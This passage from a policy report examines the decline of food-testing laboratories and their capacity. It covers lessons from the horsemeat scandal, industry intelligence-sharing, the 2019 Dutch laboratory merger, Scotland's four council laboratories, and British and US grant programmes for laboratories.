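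More tests of the same kind would not have found horse meat, because none of them were for horse. Testing the existing samples for horse probably would have found it. According to FoodNavigator's *Food testing facility decline is concern from horse meat review* (2013), British companies had reported 5,430 test results by 1 March 2013, of which 44 (0.8 per cent) showed more than 1 per cent horse DNA. If the same share of products had contained horse in 2012, and if all 833 samples had been randomly chosen beef products tested for horse, the chance of at least one positive would have been over 99 per cent.

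By the end of August the companies had tested 24,480 samples and found 47 positives, or 0.19 per cent. At that lower rate, the chance of at least one positive among the 833 samples would have been about 80 per cent. The earlier rate is probably a better guide to 2012, because companies had had less time to remove suspect products. Both estimates are too high if many of the 833 samples were not beef, but they suggest that the choice of test mattered more than the number of samples. Budget cuts may still have contributed, since an officer who can take only a few samples has less reason to try an unlikely test.

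Tests across the EU found more than 1 per cent horse DNA in 4.66 per cent of products, but this does not prove that Britain had less of a problem. Elliott told MPs in the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence: Food supply networks* (2014) that British sampling had been larger, much more random and less targeted than sampling elsewhere in Europe.

### How the laboratories coped

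Public analysts and the government disagreed about whether the laboratories had enough capacity for the emergency. In HM Government's *Note of meeting with the Association of Public Analysts (APA)* (2013), Elizabeth Moran, the association's president, said that only six of the UK's roughly 15 public analysts' laboratories could do all the horsemeat analysis, and that five of those first had to obtain reagents and validate a method. By her account, staff worked long hours and put other samples aside, and some laboratories were still catching up in July. She said it had been "touch and go" whether they would meet the deadlines.

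A few hundred extra samples seem to have been enough to disrupt the laboratories' routine work during the emergency. The Food Standards Agency's programme of council sampling produced 514 tests in three phases, or fewer than 90 for each of the six laboratories if they shared the work equally. Councils also sent samples of their own, so the true load was higher.

The government replied that the laboratories had shown they had enough capacity by testing a high volume of samples to tight deadlines, with help from others in Europe. The two accounts could both be true, because the laboratories could have met their deadlines by delaying other work. The National Audit Office did not dispute that the laboratories had coped this time, but warned that the decline in public analysts could leave too little capacity for a future incident.

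Elliott concluded in December 2013 that official laboratories were "showing clear signs of strain". Foreign laboratories might not help in a Europe-wide crisis, because British samples could end up in a queue with everyone else's. Elliott therefore wanted to keep a public-sector "spine" of laboratories alongside private ones, which would also stop one company from controlling the market. When the committee raised the government's view again in November 2014, Elliott said there had "maybe" been enough capacity, but that quite a lot of food businesses had had to find laboratories overseas.

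### What food companies test

Companies did a lot of testing before the horsemeat scandal. Tesco alone ran 22,000 tests a year on its suppliers' products, according to the National Audit Office, yet the burger with the most horse in the Irish survey came from Tesco. Elliott told MPs that Sainsbury's had been the only retailer to test meat for DNA, and that the scandal had not affected it. The DNA tests may have deterred Sainsbury's suppliers from cheating, though one retailer's experience could also be luck. Like public testing, most industry testing missed horsemeat because hardly anyone looked for it.

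Companies then increased their testing. One large processor told Elliott that its programme had grown tenfold, and retailers began paying into a shared fund for tests and pooling the results. The industry also set up the Food Industry Intelligence Network to share test results and information about fraud. By 2022 the network accounted for more than 50,000 authenticity tests a year, according to the Food Standards Agency. That is about five times as many as the chemical samples that councils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland took in 2019. The comparison is rough because one sample may go through several tests. But many of the councils' samples were not for authenticity, so the gap in authenticity testing is probably wider.

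The total does not measure how useful the tests were. After the scandal, some companies tested prime cuts of beef for horse even though the meat came from abattoirs that handled only cattle. In the formula, p was close to zero for these tests, so even thousands of them would have found almost nothing. The network's total also covers only authenticity tests. Companies may test separately for undeclared peanuts or mould toxins, the most serious faults in the Dubai-style chocolates, but there is no published national count of those tests.

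Industry testing can still save councils money. Elliott told MPs that councils should not repeat tests that companies had already done. If supermarkets regularly test their own minced beef, a council with a budget for 50 samples may learn more by testing beef from independent butchers. But the council needs to know what the supermarkets have tested and what they found to make that choice.

### Who sees the results

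In 2013, companies had to tell the authorities if they had reason to believe that food they had supplied was unsafe. They had no similar duty when food was safe but did not match its label. A retailer that found beef in its lamb burgers could change supplier without telling the Food Standards Agency, and the supplier could keep selling to others. The agency had asked companies to share more of their test results, but they were reluctant for commercial reasons.

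The scandal briefly changed this, as the pressure was evidently high enough for officials to obtain company data. The government required businesses to run authenticity tests on processed beef and give the agency the results, and asked major retailers to publish theirs every three months, according to its statement *Processed beef products and horse meat*.

For normal times, Elliott recommended a voluntary system. After discussions with companies and their lawyers, Elliott believed that companies were very unlikely to give intelligence directly to the agency unless the names were removed first. The report therefore proposed a "safe haven" that the industry would fund and run, with legal protection for what companies disclosed. The Food Industry Intelligence Network follows this design. A legal host makes the results anonymous, and Campden BRI, a food research organisation, keeps the database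 and writes regular reports for members, according to Campden BRI's *Food Industry Intelligence Network (fiin)*. The network has also agreed to exchange information with the Food Standards Agency's National Food Crime Unit, Food Standards Scotland and the Irish authority, according to Meat Management's *industry group tackles food fraud through intelligence*.

Regulators can use anonymous results to decide which foods to investigate, but not necessarily which companies to visit. If the network's data showed frequent adulteration of oregano, officers would still have to find the adulterated oregano, take formal samples and send them to a public analyst before a council could prosecute. Industry data therefore can't replace the laboratory that certifies the result.

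A law that forced companies to disclose every failed authenticity test would give regulators the missing names. It might also lead companies to test less, because those that don't test have no failures to disclose. Regulators could reduce that risk by requiring certain tests as well as disclosure, as the government did for processed beef in 2013, but companies would then have to pay for the tests.

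### Businesses outside the network

The network had collated more than 250,000 results when Public Sector Catering reported on its membership. A fifth of members had a turnover of £100 million or less, so most were very large businesses. The network wanted more members from alcoholic drinks, commodity ingredients and "food to go" restaurants, sectors it called "highly vulnerable to fraud" in the article.

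An independent butcher or a small importer of chocolate is unlikely to belong, and probably could not afford much testing of its own. The 2025/26 survey found many of its failures in businesses like these. Small firms may benefit when they buy from a wholesaler that tests, but the wholesaler's tests cannot detect a butcher who later substitutes sheep for goat. Industry testing therefore fills the gap best in large companies' supply chains and leaves much of the rest to councils.

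### Whether the decline has caused harm

The best evidence against alarm comes from food hygiene. Murrell, Clough and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the effects of reductions in local government expenditure on food safety*, studied 288 English councils between 2009/10 and 2019/20. After inflation, councils' average spending on food safety fell from £3.14 to £2.27 per person. Hygiene staffing fell by nearly a quarter, and inspections and other checks per business fell by 18 per cent. Yet the share of food businesses with a hygiene rating of at least 3 out of 5 rose from 88 per cent in 2012/13 to 94 per cent in 2019/20. The researchers found no evidence that businesses' ratings got worse where councils cut spending or staff. The National Audit Office also reported in 2013 that, according to the agency's monitoring, staff cuts had so far not affected national outcomes.

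These findings make it less likely that the cuts caused a collapse in kitchen hygiene, but the study could have missed a smaller effect. Murrell and colleagues compared each council with itself over time and allowed for a steady national trend. If cuts had lowered standards at about the same rate across the country, the model would have attributed much of the damage to that trend. The staffing results suggest that this can happen. The model linked a £1 cut in spending per person to only 2 per cent fewer staff, but staffing fell by nearly a quarter while spending per person fell by 87p.

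Hygiene ratings also cover little of what laboratories test for. An officer can see a dirty kitchen during a visit, but not an undeclared allergen in a sealed chocolate bar. Councils had protected hygiene inspections by doing less food standards work, so mislabelling could increase while hygiene ratings stayed good. Restaurants also have an incentive to keep their kitchens clean, because customers can look up their ratings.

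Even for food poisoning, no one has measured the link to spending cuts. A 2024 research plan by Murrell, Clough and colleagues, *Understanding the impact funding cuts on Environmental and regulatory services*, proposed comparing councils' spending with hospital admissions, calls to the NHS 111 helpline and laboratory reports of infections such as salmonella. The 2026 paper still listed the effect on illness as a question for further research.

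No published study appears to link the decline of public analysts' laboratories to measured harm. Such harm would be difficult to detect. Mislabelling sheep meat as goat does not put buyers in hospital, and councils that test less food also record fewer failures. When Elliott asked all 43 police forces what information they had on food crime, every one reported none, because their databases had no category for food.

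Researchers could look for an effect of laboratory closures by buying the same foods at random every year and comparing areas that lost a laboratory with areas that kept one. The agency's retail survey cannot provide this comparison, because it targets suspected foods and changes which foods it tests as new risks emerge. Because of the horsemeat scandal, companies destroyed several thousand products and 30 per cent of consumers in one survey bought less processed meat. But British officials were not testing for that fraud, and nobody has shown that more laboratories would have prevented it.

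## Merging laboratories into larger ones

A merger can preserve testing if the new laboratory keeps the existing staff and most of the savings. The Netherlands merged two food laboratories in 2019 and has kept its volume of testing roughly steady, though the new institute is struggling to maintain every type of test the law now requires. Scotland has discussed a merger for years but still has four separate council laboratories.

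The number of public analysts' laboratories in England and Wales fell from nine to five through separate closures rather than mergers. A merger plan has to settle what happens to the staff, methods and instruments. When West Yorkshire's public analyst service closed in 2018, six posts disappeared and the councils bought their tests elsewhere. In a planned merger, some of the staff might have moved to the laboratory that took over the samples.

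### What a merger saves and risks

Take two laboratories like the one in the earlier worked example, after its budget cut. Each has £720,000 a year, fixed costs of £600,000 and a further cost of £50 per sample, so each can test 2,400 samples. Suppose that a merged laboratory needs fewer instruments and managers, which reduces the combined fixed costs from £1.2 million to £900,000. With both budgets it could test

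(1,440,000 − 900,000) / 50 = 10,800 samples

If the funders take back the £300,000 saving, the merged laboratory can test only 4,800 samples, the same number as the two laboratories could test between them. Every further £100,000 they take reduces testing by another 2,000 samples. The merger can therefore more than double testing or reduce it, depending on how much the funders take back.

Merging also costs money at the start. If moving staff and equipment cost £1 million, the annual saving of £300,000 would take more than three years to repay it. But a merged laboratory receives more orders for each rare test, which lowers the cost per order of keeping the method ready.

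The main risk is that a fault at one site can stop all testing. Suppose every laboratory has a 2 per cent chance each year of a long shutdown, for instance after a fire or the loss of its accreditation. A test that only one laboratory offers then has a 2 per cent chance each year of becoming unavailable. If two laboratories offer it and their problems are unrelated, the chance that both shut down in the same year is 0.04 per cent.

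Samples may also have to travel further, which matters most for microbiology. Council officers may lose touch with a local analyst who knows the area's food businesses and can suggest what to test.

### The Dutch merger

The Netherlands Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority used to run its own laboratory for food and animal feed. RIKILT, a research institute at Wageningen University & Research, worked mainly for the authority and the agriculture ministry. On 1 June 2019 the two merged to form Wageningen Food Safety Research. About 130 people came from the authority's laboratory and more than 220 from RIKILT, according to Sikkema's *Merged Rikilt and NVWA lab get new name*.

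The agriculture minister had explained the decision to parliament a year earlier, in *Brief van de minister van Landbouw, Natuur en Voedselkwaliteit* (Ministerie van Landbouw, Natuur en Voedselkwaliteit, 2018). The authority's laboratory, which concentrated on testing samples, was too small to make full use of new techniques and had too little capacity to respond flexibly to emergencies. The minister expected the merged institute to do better on both counts, but the letter included no promise of a saving. The authority's testing was to stay within the existing budget of €16.9 million a year.

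### Did it take 14 years?

The Food Standards Agency told its board in 2022 that the Netherlands had taken 14 years to centralise its laboratories and had invested heavily in a central facility. This was one of its reasons for not copying the Dutch model. It gave no dates or source for the 14 years, and the Dutch accounts of the merger confirm only that the process was long.

Counting back 14 years from the merger gives a start in 2005, when the authority was already reorganising. *NVWA Laboratory*, a page by the architecture firm VenhoevenCS, describes a new building in Zwijndrecht, near Rotterdam, that the firm designed for the authority in 2003 during a large and difficult reorganisation. By 2018 the authority's food and feed laboratory shared a building with RIKILT in Wageningen. The 14 years may therefore include an earlier stage in which the authority gathered its food testing in one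 place.

The last stage of the merger is better documented. An assessment of RIKILT was due in 2016, but the merger already seemed close enough to wait for, according to Wageningen University & Research's *Assessment report Wageningen Food Safety Research*. In June 2018 the minister set the merger date as 1 January 2019. The two organisations signed the agreement on 14 January, according to Ministerie van Landbouw, Natuur en Voedselkwaliteit's *Brief van de minister van Landbouw, Natuur en Voedselkwaliteit* (2019), and the merger took effect five months after the original date. In Wageningen University & Research's *Wageningen Food Safety Research* (2021), the institute's director, Robert van Gorcom, called the merger long overdue.

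Even this stage took at least three years, although the two laboratories already shared a building and their staff belonged to the same pension fund. A country whose laboratories were in different cities would also have to move people and instruments, and perhaps build new premises. The Food Standards Agency's figure is uncertain, but the agency had good reason to expect a slow process.

### Testing since the Dutch merger

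The consultancy Berenschot reviewed the institute's enforcement work from 2019 to 2023 and judged the quality of testing favourably in *Evaluatie WOT-VV Handhaving* (Oostdijk, de Vries and colleagues, 2024). The institute kept its accreditation every year, and officials who used its services said it had whatever expertise they needed. The review did not cover the merger, so it does not compare testing before and after.

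The people Berenschot consulted said the number of samples was steady but the range of required tests had grown. Since 2019, the EU had added or extended rules on substances such as PFAS, dioxins and plant toxins, and on new foods such as insects.

Wageningen has an advantage over the British system because the same staff develop new methods under a research programme and then use them on the authority's samples. In Britain, a National Reference Laboratory may develop a method, but each public analyst's laboratory must then find the money to adopt it. The Dutch arrangement works less well for microbiology, which is not part of the research programme, so the money for new methods has to come from the enforcement budget.

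That budget rose from €16.2 million in 2020 to €23.6 million in 2021, when the government transferred 14 projects, mainly testing, from the research programme to the authority's control. Most of the increase probably reflects this change in who managed the work. The planned budget for 2023 was €26.8 million, 14 per cent more than in 2021 before adjusting for inflation. The institute overspent in 2020, 2021 and 2022.

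The growing range of tests may still force cuts. Each new specialism needs trained staff, but the institute said that the hours it could charge for had not risen. Oostdijk and colleagues warned that the institute would eventually have to choose which expertise to give up, and people at a meeting to check the findings thought this could happen soon. If the institute lost a test, the authority might be unable to enforce the corresponding rule.

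The ministries accepted that the problem was growing but did not treat it as urgent. The agriculture ministry said it did not recognise a shortage in enforcement testing, because neither the authority nor the institute had asked for more money. The ministry had approved extra money for the research programme when the institute asked. The warning had not reached the people who could pay, although a single national laboratory should make it easier for a government to see what testing it needs.

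### Speed and emergencies

Merging did not guarantee a steady flow of work either. The authority's import inspectors said commercial laboratories were faster and importers complained about delays. The institute replied that the authority delivered samples in small, irregular batches, and that commercial laboratories might not follow the same rules. In 2022 the authority logged 18 problems with the institute's work, nine of them about slow results. The reviewers found no delay serious enough to harm the authority's core work, though they received little hard information on turnaround times. They recommended that the authority deliver more samples together.

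The minister had also promised a laboratory large enough to respond flexibly to incidents. When EU rules required many more pesticide checks on oranges from Egypt, the institute did them but ran short of capacity for its other official work.

In an emergency, the institute is supposed to postpone development projects and low-priority tests first, then compulsory tests, and quality assurance last. This frees staff quickly, but postponing a project delays a method that the laboratory may need later. The institute wanted funding to keep its microbiology staff ready for a crisis. The authority and the health ministry saw no need, since no crisis had occurred in the enforcement programme and the institute could change its priorities. The reviewers did not settle the disagreement, but they noted that the institute had changed its priorities several times. The merger does not seem to have created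 much spare capacity, at least for pesticides.

### The price of independence

Wageningen Food Safety Research may not test for companies or campaign groups. The authority often has to defend its decisions in court against businesses with a lot of money at stake, so the government wants to avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest. The institute may work for other public bodies and join some research projects with permission.

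Between 2019 and 2023 the authority approved 21 of 22 requests to run tests for others and 158 of 168 requests to do outside research. The rules were stricter than these rates suggest, because the institute seldom applied when it expected a refusal. It did hardly any testing for outside customers, and said it therefore had no financial reserve. It also said the restrictions frustrated its researchers, but the reviewers could not establish whether anyone had left because of the restrictions.

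The Dutch institute has given up most of the private income that can help British laboratories withstand cuts in public money. Its independence is clearer as a result, but it relies more on the government to fund expertise it rarely uses. Oostdijk and colleagues suggested either providing more public money for this expertise or looking for a way to allow more outside work.

The contract also requires the university's research organisation to contact the authority immediately if the institute loses a quality certificate, but the authority would still need another laboratory to do the tests.

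### Scotland's four laboratories

Aberdeen, Dundee, Edinburgh and Glasgow city councils each run a public analyst's laboratory, and the four serve all 32 Scottish councils. The laboratories test food for bacteria as well as analysing its chemistry. They also do some non-food work, such as checking water systems for Legionella. Food Standards Scotland's *Official Food and Feed Laboratory Services in Scotland* (2022), a paper for the regulator's board, describes how the service declined.

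The other 28 councils are not obliged to use the four laboratories, and many had withdrawn from old commitments to help fund them. Scotland had kept its laboratories open, but they had much less work. By 2023/24 Scottish councils were taking only about 930 samples a year for each laboratory. Food Standards Scotland reported that the laboratories duplicated some routine tests while lacking capacity or capability in other areas.

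An earlier review had recommended putting all four laboratories under shared management and funding. The idea had wide support, but councils could not agree on how to carry it out, and no formal proposal reached the political leaders of COSLA, the body that represents Scottish councils. Food Standards Scotland proposed a new plan in November 2019, but Brexit and the pandemic interrupted it.

The paper does not explain why the councils failed to agree, but the way they share costs may be part of the reason. If 32 councils split £3.2 million of fixed costs equally, each would pay £100,000. If eight left, the remaining 24 would each have to pay about £133,000, which would give them a reason to leave too. Councils that left could still buy individual tests while the others kept the laboratories open. A voluntary agreement would therefore be fragile even if every council wanted the laboratories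 to survive.

### The two designs of 2022

Food Standards Scotland therefore proposed national funding in June 2022, with two possible designs.

In a shared service, the four laboratories would stay with their councils but work together under a formal agreement, with funding that individual councils could not cut. Each would do routine tests and have its own specialism. This would reduce duplication without sending every sample to one city. If only Dundee could do a particular test, a shutdown there would stop that test, as it would in a single national laboratory, but the other three laboratories' tests would still be available.

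In the other design, the Scottish Government or Food Standards Scotland would run all four laboratories as one national service. Managers could then close or combine sites, or share work with the laboratories of the health service and the environmental regulator. Food Standards Scotland warned that a national service must not neglect water testing and other non-food work or lose the chance to earn private income.

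Both designs needed new money. Food Standards Scotland was spending £150,000 to £200,000 a year on tests at the four laboratories and planned to raise this to between £500,000 and £700,000. It said even the higher amount would not keep the service going. The paper asked the board to seek ministers' support for a fully costed business case, but acknowledged that a business case would not guarantee funding.

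A national service would depend on the national budget, which has also been under pressure, rather than on 32 councils agreeing to pay.

### Scotland's position in 2026

Scotland still had four laboratories in December 2025, according to Food Standards Scotland's *Annual Science Update* (2025). The regulator's chair had written to the public health minister about the risk to the laboratories, which led to a working group under Public Health Scotland, the national public health body. The group was designing a new way to run the service and planned to consult on it by spring 2026.

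Meanwhile, Food Standards Scotland had become an important customer of the laboratories. In 2025/26 its targeted programme covered more than 900 samples, and a trial survey of ordinary shopping added 311. Together these equal about a third of the samples that Scottish councils took in 2023/24. The agency also gave the laboratories £30,000 for equipment and accreditation, which is enough to help improve a few methods but would pay only a small part of one laboratory's running costs.

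The regulator's funding has been unpredictable, which makes it risky for a laboratory to hire a chemist on the basis of one good year. The regulator's science budget, excluding staff, fell by 22 per cent in 2024/25 and rose by about 45 per cent the next year. For 2026/27 it planned to cut research and data spending by 44 per cent, and expected this to limit its surveillance, according to a board paper by Food Standards Scotland (2026). It still pays for some council sampling. Food Standards Scotland's *FSS Funded LA Food Sampling Programme 2026* (2026) includes 50 samples each of pistachios and fresh herbs, to test for salmonella and, in the herbs, other bacteria.

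Food Standards Scotland's core funding, excluding money for its extra duties after Brexit, rose by 13 per cent, from £15.7 million in 2015 to £17.8 million in 2026/27. Prices rose by 39.9 per cent over the same period, so the core budget lost about a fifth of its value. Legally required checks on meat, shellfish, animal feed and wine now cost the equivalent of 54 per cent of the regulator's total allocation, before deducting income from charges. Like the councils, it is under pressure to protect compulsory checks by cutting research and surveillance.

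It is considering charging the shellfish and feed industries, from 2028/29 at the earliest. The charges would ease pressure on its budget only if the Scottish Government did not cut its funding by the same amount.

Complete centralisation does not look likely soon. Food Standards Scotland is also reforming food law enforcement more widely, and was considering how to fit the laboratory plans into that programme. Its *Alignment of Public Service Reform and FSS Strategy* (June 2026) describes the programme as having "no centralisation agenda". A national laboratory service remains possible, since all workable options are still open, but a shared service would fit more easily with the regulator's stated approach.

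### When a merger preserves testing

The number of laboratories is a poor guide to how much testing survives.

| Area | Laboratories | Volume of testing | Range of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 9 in 2013, 5 in 2022 | Chemical samples fell 64% from 2013/14 to 2019, including Northern Ireland | Ten areas of limited or no capability in 2022 |
| Scotland | 4 in 2022, 4 in 2025 | All samples fell 59% from 2013/14 to 2023/24 | Gaps in some key areas |
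| Netherlands | 2 before the 2019 merger, 1 after | Roughly steady from 2019 to 2023 | Grew, but under strain |

The Dutch volume is based on what the people involved told the reviewers, so it is less reliable than the British sample counts. The Netherlands also differed from Britain in ways besides its number of laboratories. One national authority agreed a yearly programme of work with the institute under a five-year contract, and the government did not use the merger to cut the testing budget. Scotland could adopt those arrangements without closing any of its four laboratories.

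Evidence from other countries is less detailed. Food Standards Scotland said that laboratories with different specialisms in Ireland had become more efficient and more capable, but it gave no figures. Many German states merged laboratories or cut their budgets, and Germany missed its sampling target, but this may be because it had too few people to take samples.

This evidence favours merging laboratories that do different kinds of work, and moving their staff with them. The Dutch authority's laboratory was good at routine testing and RIKILT at research, so each had strengths the other needed. Scotland's four laboratories overlap more, so merging them could save more on duplicated tests. The government would then be more tempted to take the savings, although Food Standards Scotland said in 2022 that the service needed more money under either design.

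Before merging laboratories, a government could record how many samples they test and which of their methods are accredited, so that the effects of the merger are easier to judge. It could then guarantee the merged laboratory enough money to test as many samples and keep the same methods accredited for several years.

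## Central government grants, given and withdrawn

Central government grants can keep a testing laboratory open when its usual customers cut back, but they often end before the costs they help cover. The Food Standards Agency ended a national programme of council sampling in 2016/17 and began supporting public analysts' laboratories in new ways in 2020. None of these laboratories appears to have closed since 2019, but councils' chemical sampling has stayed far below its old level. In 2025, the US federal government cut its grants to state food laboratories, and 12 fewer laboratories received money.

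### The national sampling programme

The Food Standards Agency used to pay for part of councils' food sampling through its National Coordinated Sampling Programme, which cost £2.2 million at its peak in 2013/14. The agency ended the programme in 2016/17. It later told its board, without giving supporting figures, that the programme had been complex and poor value for money and had not produced the results the agency wanted.

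Many councils struggled to replace the money. The agency accepted that sampling fell partly because the programme ended, and said that councils had become more likely to buy cheap tests for problems they already knew about.

The timing is consistent with the end of the programme having reduced sampling. In England, the two steepest yearly falls before the pandemic came in 2016/17 and 2017/18, when the total dropped by 15 and then 14 per cent. But councils were also cutting their own budgets in those years, and in Wales sampling rose by 7 per cent in 2017/18. The programme's £2.2 million would buy 11,000 to 14,700 meat species tests at 2022 prices of £150 to £200 each. Councils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland took about 18,500 fewer chemical samples in 2019 than in 2013/14, so the end of the programme could explain much of the loss but probably not all of it.

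Whether the programme was poor value depends on which benefits the agency counted. A test that finds nothing wrong adds little to an enforcement record, but the fee still helps a laboratory pay its chemists. The agency now says that its own retail surveys also help to maintain laboratories' capability, by sending them a flow of samples.

### The four options of 2022

By 2022 only five public analysts' laboratories remained in England and Wales, and the agency compared four ways of responding. It ruled out doing nothing because earlier reviews had warned of gaps in testing and called on it to improve the system.

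Running the laboratories itself would have given the agency the most control. It could have designed a single service to cover every gap, much as the UK Health Security Agency does for microbiology. But it had no suitable laboratories and expected very high costs. Councils also already had contracts with the existing laboratories. Judging by the Dutch example, the change could take more than a decade, and more laboratories might close in the meantime.

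The agency rejected greater reliance on private companies because of what had followed the closure of the Forensic Science Service. It chose targeted support, paying existing laboratories to fill particular gaps, subject to performance targets and other conditions. It had managed the National Reference Laboratories in a similar way for decades without owning them. Targeted support also let the agency act quickly and give the money to another laboratory if one closed or lost its accreditation.

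The agency acknowledged this plan's main weakness, its dependence on laboratories the agency did not control. It could make its support conditional on councils continuing to back their laboratories. But a council losing £100,000 a year on a laboratory might still save money by closing it and giving up the grant.

Targeted support was meant to last two or three years while the Food Standards Agency worked out a permanent arrangement. The options included a central laboratory for testing all food and animal feed, or central funding only for specialised tests. In September 2023 the agency was also considering a national centre of excellence that would work with the existing laboratories. It planned to settle the design that financial year and start work in 2024/25, if its board approved and money was available.

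The question was still open in September 2026, when Pierce announced the review of whether the laboratory model is sustainable. The review, due in 2026/27, will also consider how the agency could work better with other public bodies and build surge capacity.

### What the British money bought

The agency obtained £2.1 million a year for 2022 to 2025, which roughly doubled its budget for this work. In cash terms, this almost matched the old sampling programme's peak cost nine years earlier, though prices had risen since. The money had to cover research and reference laboratories as well as public analysts' laboratories. The agency's 2023 update does not give a full breakdown, but it and Pierce's 2026 update report these amounts.

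| Support | Amount | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Retail surveys, 2020 to 2023 | £558,000 a year on average | Food samples and their analysis by public analysts' laboratories |
| Open grants, by September 2023 | About £500,000, to four laboratories | Work on tests for metals, DNA, allergens, additives and adulterated alcohol |
| Targeted grants, by September 2023 | £100,000 | Work on tests for pesticides, veterinary residues and authenticity |
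| Open grants, 2025/26 | £317,000 | Digital PCR, a test for the preservative EDTA, accreditation, performance trials and equipment maintenance |

The agency also spent money on training analysts.

The surveys provide the laboratories with regular income. If the five laboratories had shared the £558,000 equally, each would have received about £112,000 a year. Each laboratory tested an average of about 2,100 chemical samples for councils, which would have brought in £315,000 to £420,000 at £150 to £200 per sample. The surveys could have added between a quarter and a third to that income, before deducting the cost of buying the food. The actual shares must have been uneven, because one private company does most of the testing.

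A laboratory that knows survey samples are coming can also justify buying an instrument or adopting a new method. The agency said its surveys had encouraged this kind of investment.

Councils have also regained some central money for formal sampling. The agency funds them to sample imported food and, in a separate programme that resumed in 2022/23, to check foods that surveys and other intelligence have flagged. This second programme partly replaces the one that ended in 2016/17, but the agency chooses the targets.

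The open grants totalled about £500,000, an average of £125,000 per laboratory. The public analyst service in West Yorkshire and the laboratory in Staffordshire were each losing about £100,000 a year before they closed, so the average grant would have covered either one's losses for little more than a year, even if the rules had allowed it. Some of the 2025/26 money did pay for ordinary upkeep, including essential maintenance of mass spectrometers, which identify and measure chemicals. A laboratory with enough paying work would normally cover such upkeep from its fees.

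### Whether the British support worked

The agency said its support had prevented closures after 2019, and all five laboratories were still doing its survey work in late 2025. Pierce's 2026 update describes continued support for laboratories but does not give their number.

The agency's money may not be the main reason the five laboratories survived. Councils' chemical sampling stopped falling after 2019, apart from the pandemic year, so the laboratories were no longer losing their main source of income. They had probably also gained customers from the laboratories that closed. The new grants came only after the 2022 decision, when the five had already survived the pandemic. All five could apply for support, so there is no unsupported laboratory to compare them with.

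The agency set itself modest targets for March 2025. Together, the laboratories that received grants had to add or keep accreditation in at least two priority areas, so keeping an existing test counted towards the target. The National Reference Laboratories had to develop at least six methods and pass at least four on to public analysts' laboratories. None of the targets specified how many samples laboratories should be able to handle in an emergency.

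The support has probably widened the range of tests and made another closure less likely. It has not reversed the fall in sampling, because grants to laboratories do not pay council officers to visit shops. Councils told the agency in 2022 that they were unlikely to take many more samples.

### Federal grants to American state laboratories

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates about 80 per cent of the food supply and relies on state laboratories as well as its own (Chadwick 2026, *Quality, Safety, Traceability*). Its main grant programme for state laboratories, the Laboratory Flexible Funding Model, began in 2020 and pays them to test food for bacteria, chemicals and radioactivity. Before the cuts of 2025, it supported 55 state programmes in 40 states with $23.2 million, according to the FDA's *Grants & Cooperative Agreements (Food)*.

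Much of the evidence on the programme's results comes from the Association of Public Health Laboratories (APHL), which represents the laboratories and campaigns for their funding. According to its *Investment in Food Laboratories Protects Americans’ Health* (2025), the programme paid for the equivalent of more than 100 full-time scientists over five years. That is about two per laboratory.

Federal support for state laboratories started well before 2020. APHL's *FDA's LFFM Invests in State Laboratories to Protect Our Food Supply* (2024) describes an initial investment of $50 million and 12 years of continued funding, which helped 53 state laboratories gain accreditation or extend it to more tests. The FDA can use these laboratories' results in its enforcement. The number of laboratories able to test food for radioactivity grew from five to 18 under the later programme.

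Maryland's laboratory went from testing a few hundred samples a year to about 2,000. Its head of environmental sciences, Sinisa Urban, told Chadwick that the laboratory could not do its work without the grant. In 2022, when the FDA was investigating bacteria in powdered infant formula, the Maryland laboratory and two others tested samples for states that could not do it themselves. The following year, 12 states collected 97 samples of fruit purée in four working days to help trace lead contamination to cinnamon. The recipients chose these favourable examples, but the examples show the surge capacity that British public analysts said was stretched during the horsemeat scandal.

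The grants were losing value before the government cut them. APHL's *FDA Depends on State Public Health and Agriculture Laboratories* (June 2024) reported that funding had stayed at $23 million a year since 2020, and quoted one laboratory's estimate that the money now bought 40 per cent less. The association asked for a 40 per cent increase to make up for this, but offsetting a 40 per cent loss of purchasing power would take a 67 per cent increase. The laboratory may have meant that its costs had risen by 40 per cent, which would reduce the value of the grant by 29 per cent.

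### The cuts of 2025

In 2025 the FDA started a new round of grants with less money. The association's figures show how it divided the cut.

| | Yearly level in the previous round | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Money awarded | $26.0 million | $19.5 million |
| Laboratories funded | 55 | 43 |
| Laboratories funded for food defence | 41 | 15 |
| Projects to expand testing | 52 | 0 |

Food defence means preparing for emergencies such as poisons or radioactive material in food. The association puts the cut at 25 per cent, measured against an average of $26 million a year over the previous five years. Measured against the FDA's figure of $23.2 million, the cut is 16 per cent.

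The average award per laboratory hardly changed, falling by 4 per cent on the association's figures but rising by 7 per cent on the FDA's. The cut came mainly from ending some laboratories' grants, including some in states that had taken part in the national emergency testing network for more than 15 years. Because a laboratory's costs are mostly fixed, funding fewer laboratories adequately can preserve more testing than underfunding all of them. But a state that loses its grant may lose the ability to test its own food in an emergency.

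The FDA gave priority to routine product testing and stopped funding projects to expand what laboratories could do. By contrast, the Food Standards Agency's grants had paid mainly for new or better tests, while councils remained responsible for most routine sampling.

An American poisoning case suggests that losing development projects could leave states without tests for some poisons. In 2023 Maryland's laboratory investigated seeds that had put a woman in hospital. It used high-resolution mass spectrometry, which can identify unknown substances, and found that the seeds were yellow oleander, which is highly toxic. The emergency network's standard screening method for poisons does not cover that plant's toxins, according to the association. A development project could have given other states a suitable test, but the 2025 grants did not fund one.

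The association reports that states responded to the cuts by freezing recruitment, reducing or eliminating scientific posts, or temporarily moving staff onto state budgets. Laboratories were also struggling to replace old equipment. The association does not say how many posts were lost or how many fewer samples the laboratories tested.

Staff cuts at the federal health department also affected checks on laboratories' accuracy. In April 2025 the FDA suspended proficiency tests for a network of about 170 food laboratories, according to The Dairy Site's *FDA halts food lab quality checks amid staff cuts* (2025). It also suspended proficiency tests for milk, according to Dairy Herd Management's *U.S. FDA Suspends Milk Quality Tests Amid Workforce Cuts*. Laboratories could continue testing food, but they lost one way of checking their results. Accredited laboratories normally need proficiency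 tests, so they would have to find another provider.

Some budget pressure continued into 2026. Utah's public health laboratory told Chadwick that its latest food safety award from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, was smaller than usual. The laboratory made up the difference with other funding. It had also found a way to sequence DNA with a quarter of the usual chemicals, so a kit meant for about 96 samples could handle 384. Such savings can offset part of a cut, but they do not pay a scientist's salary.

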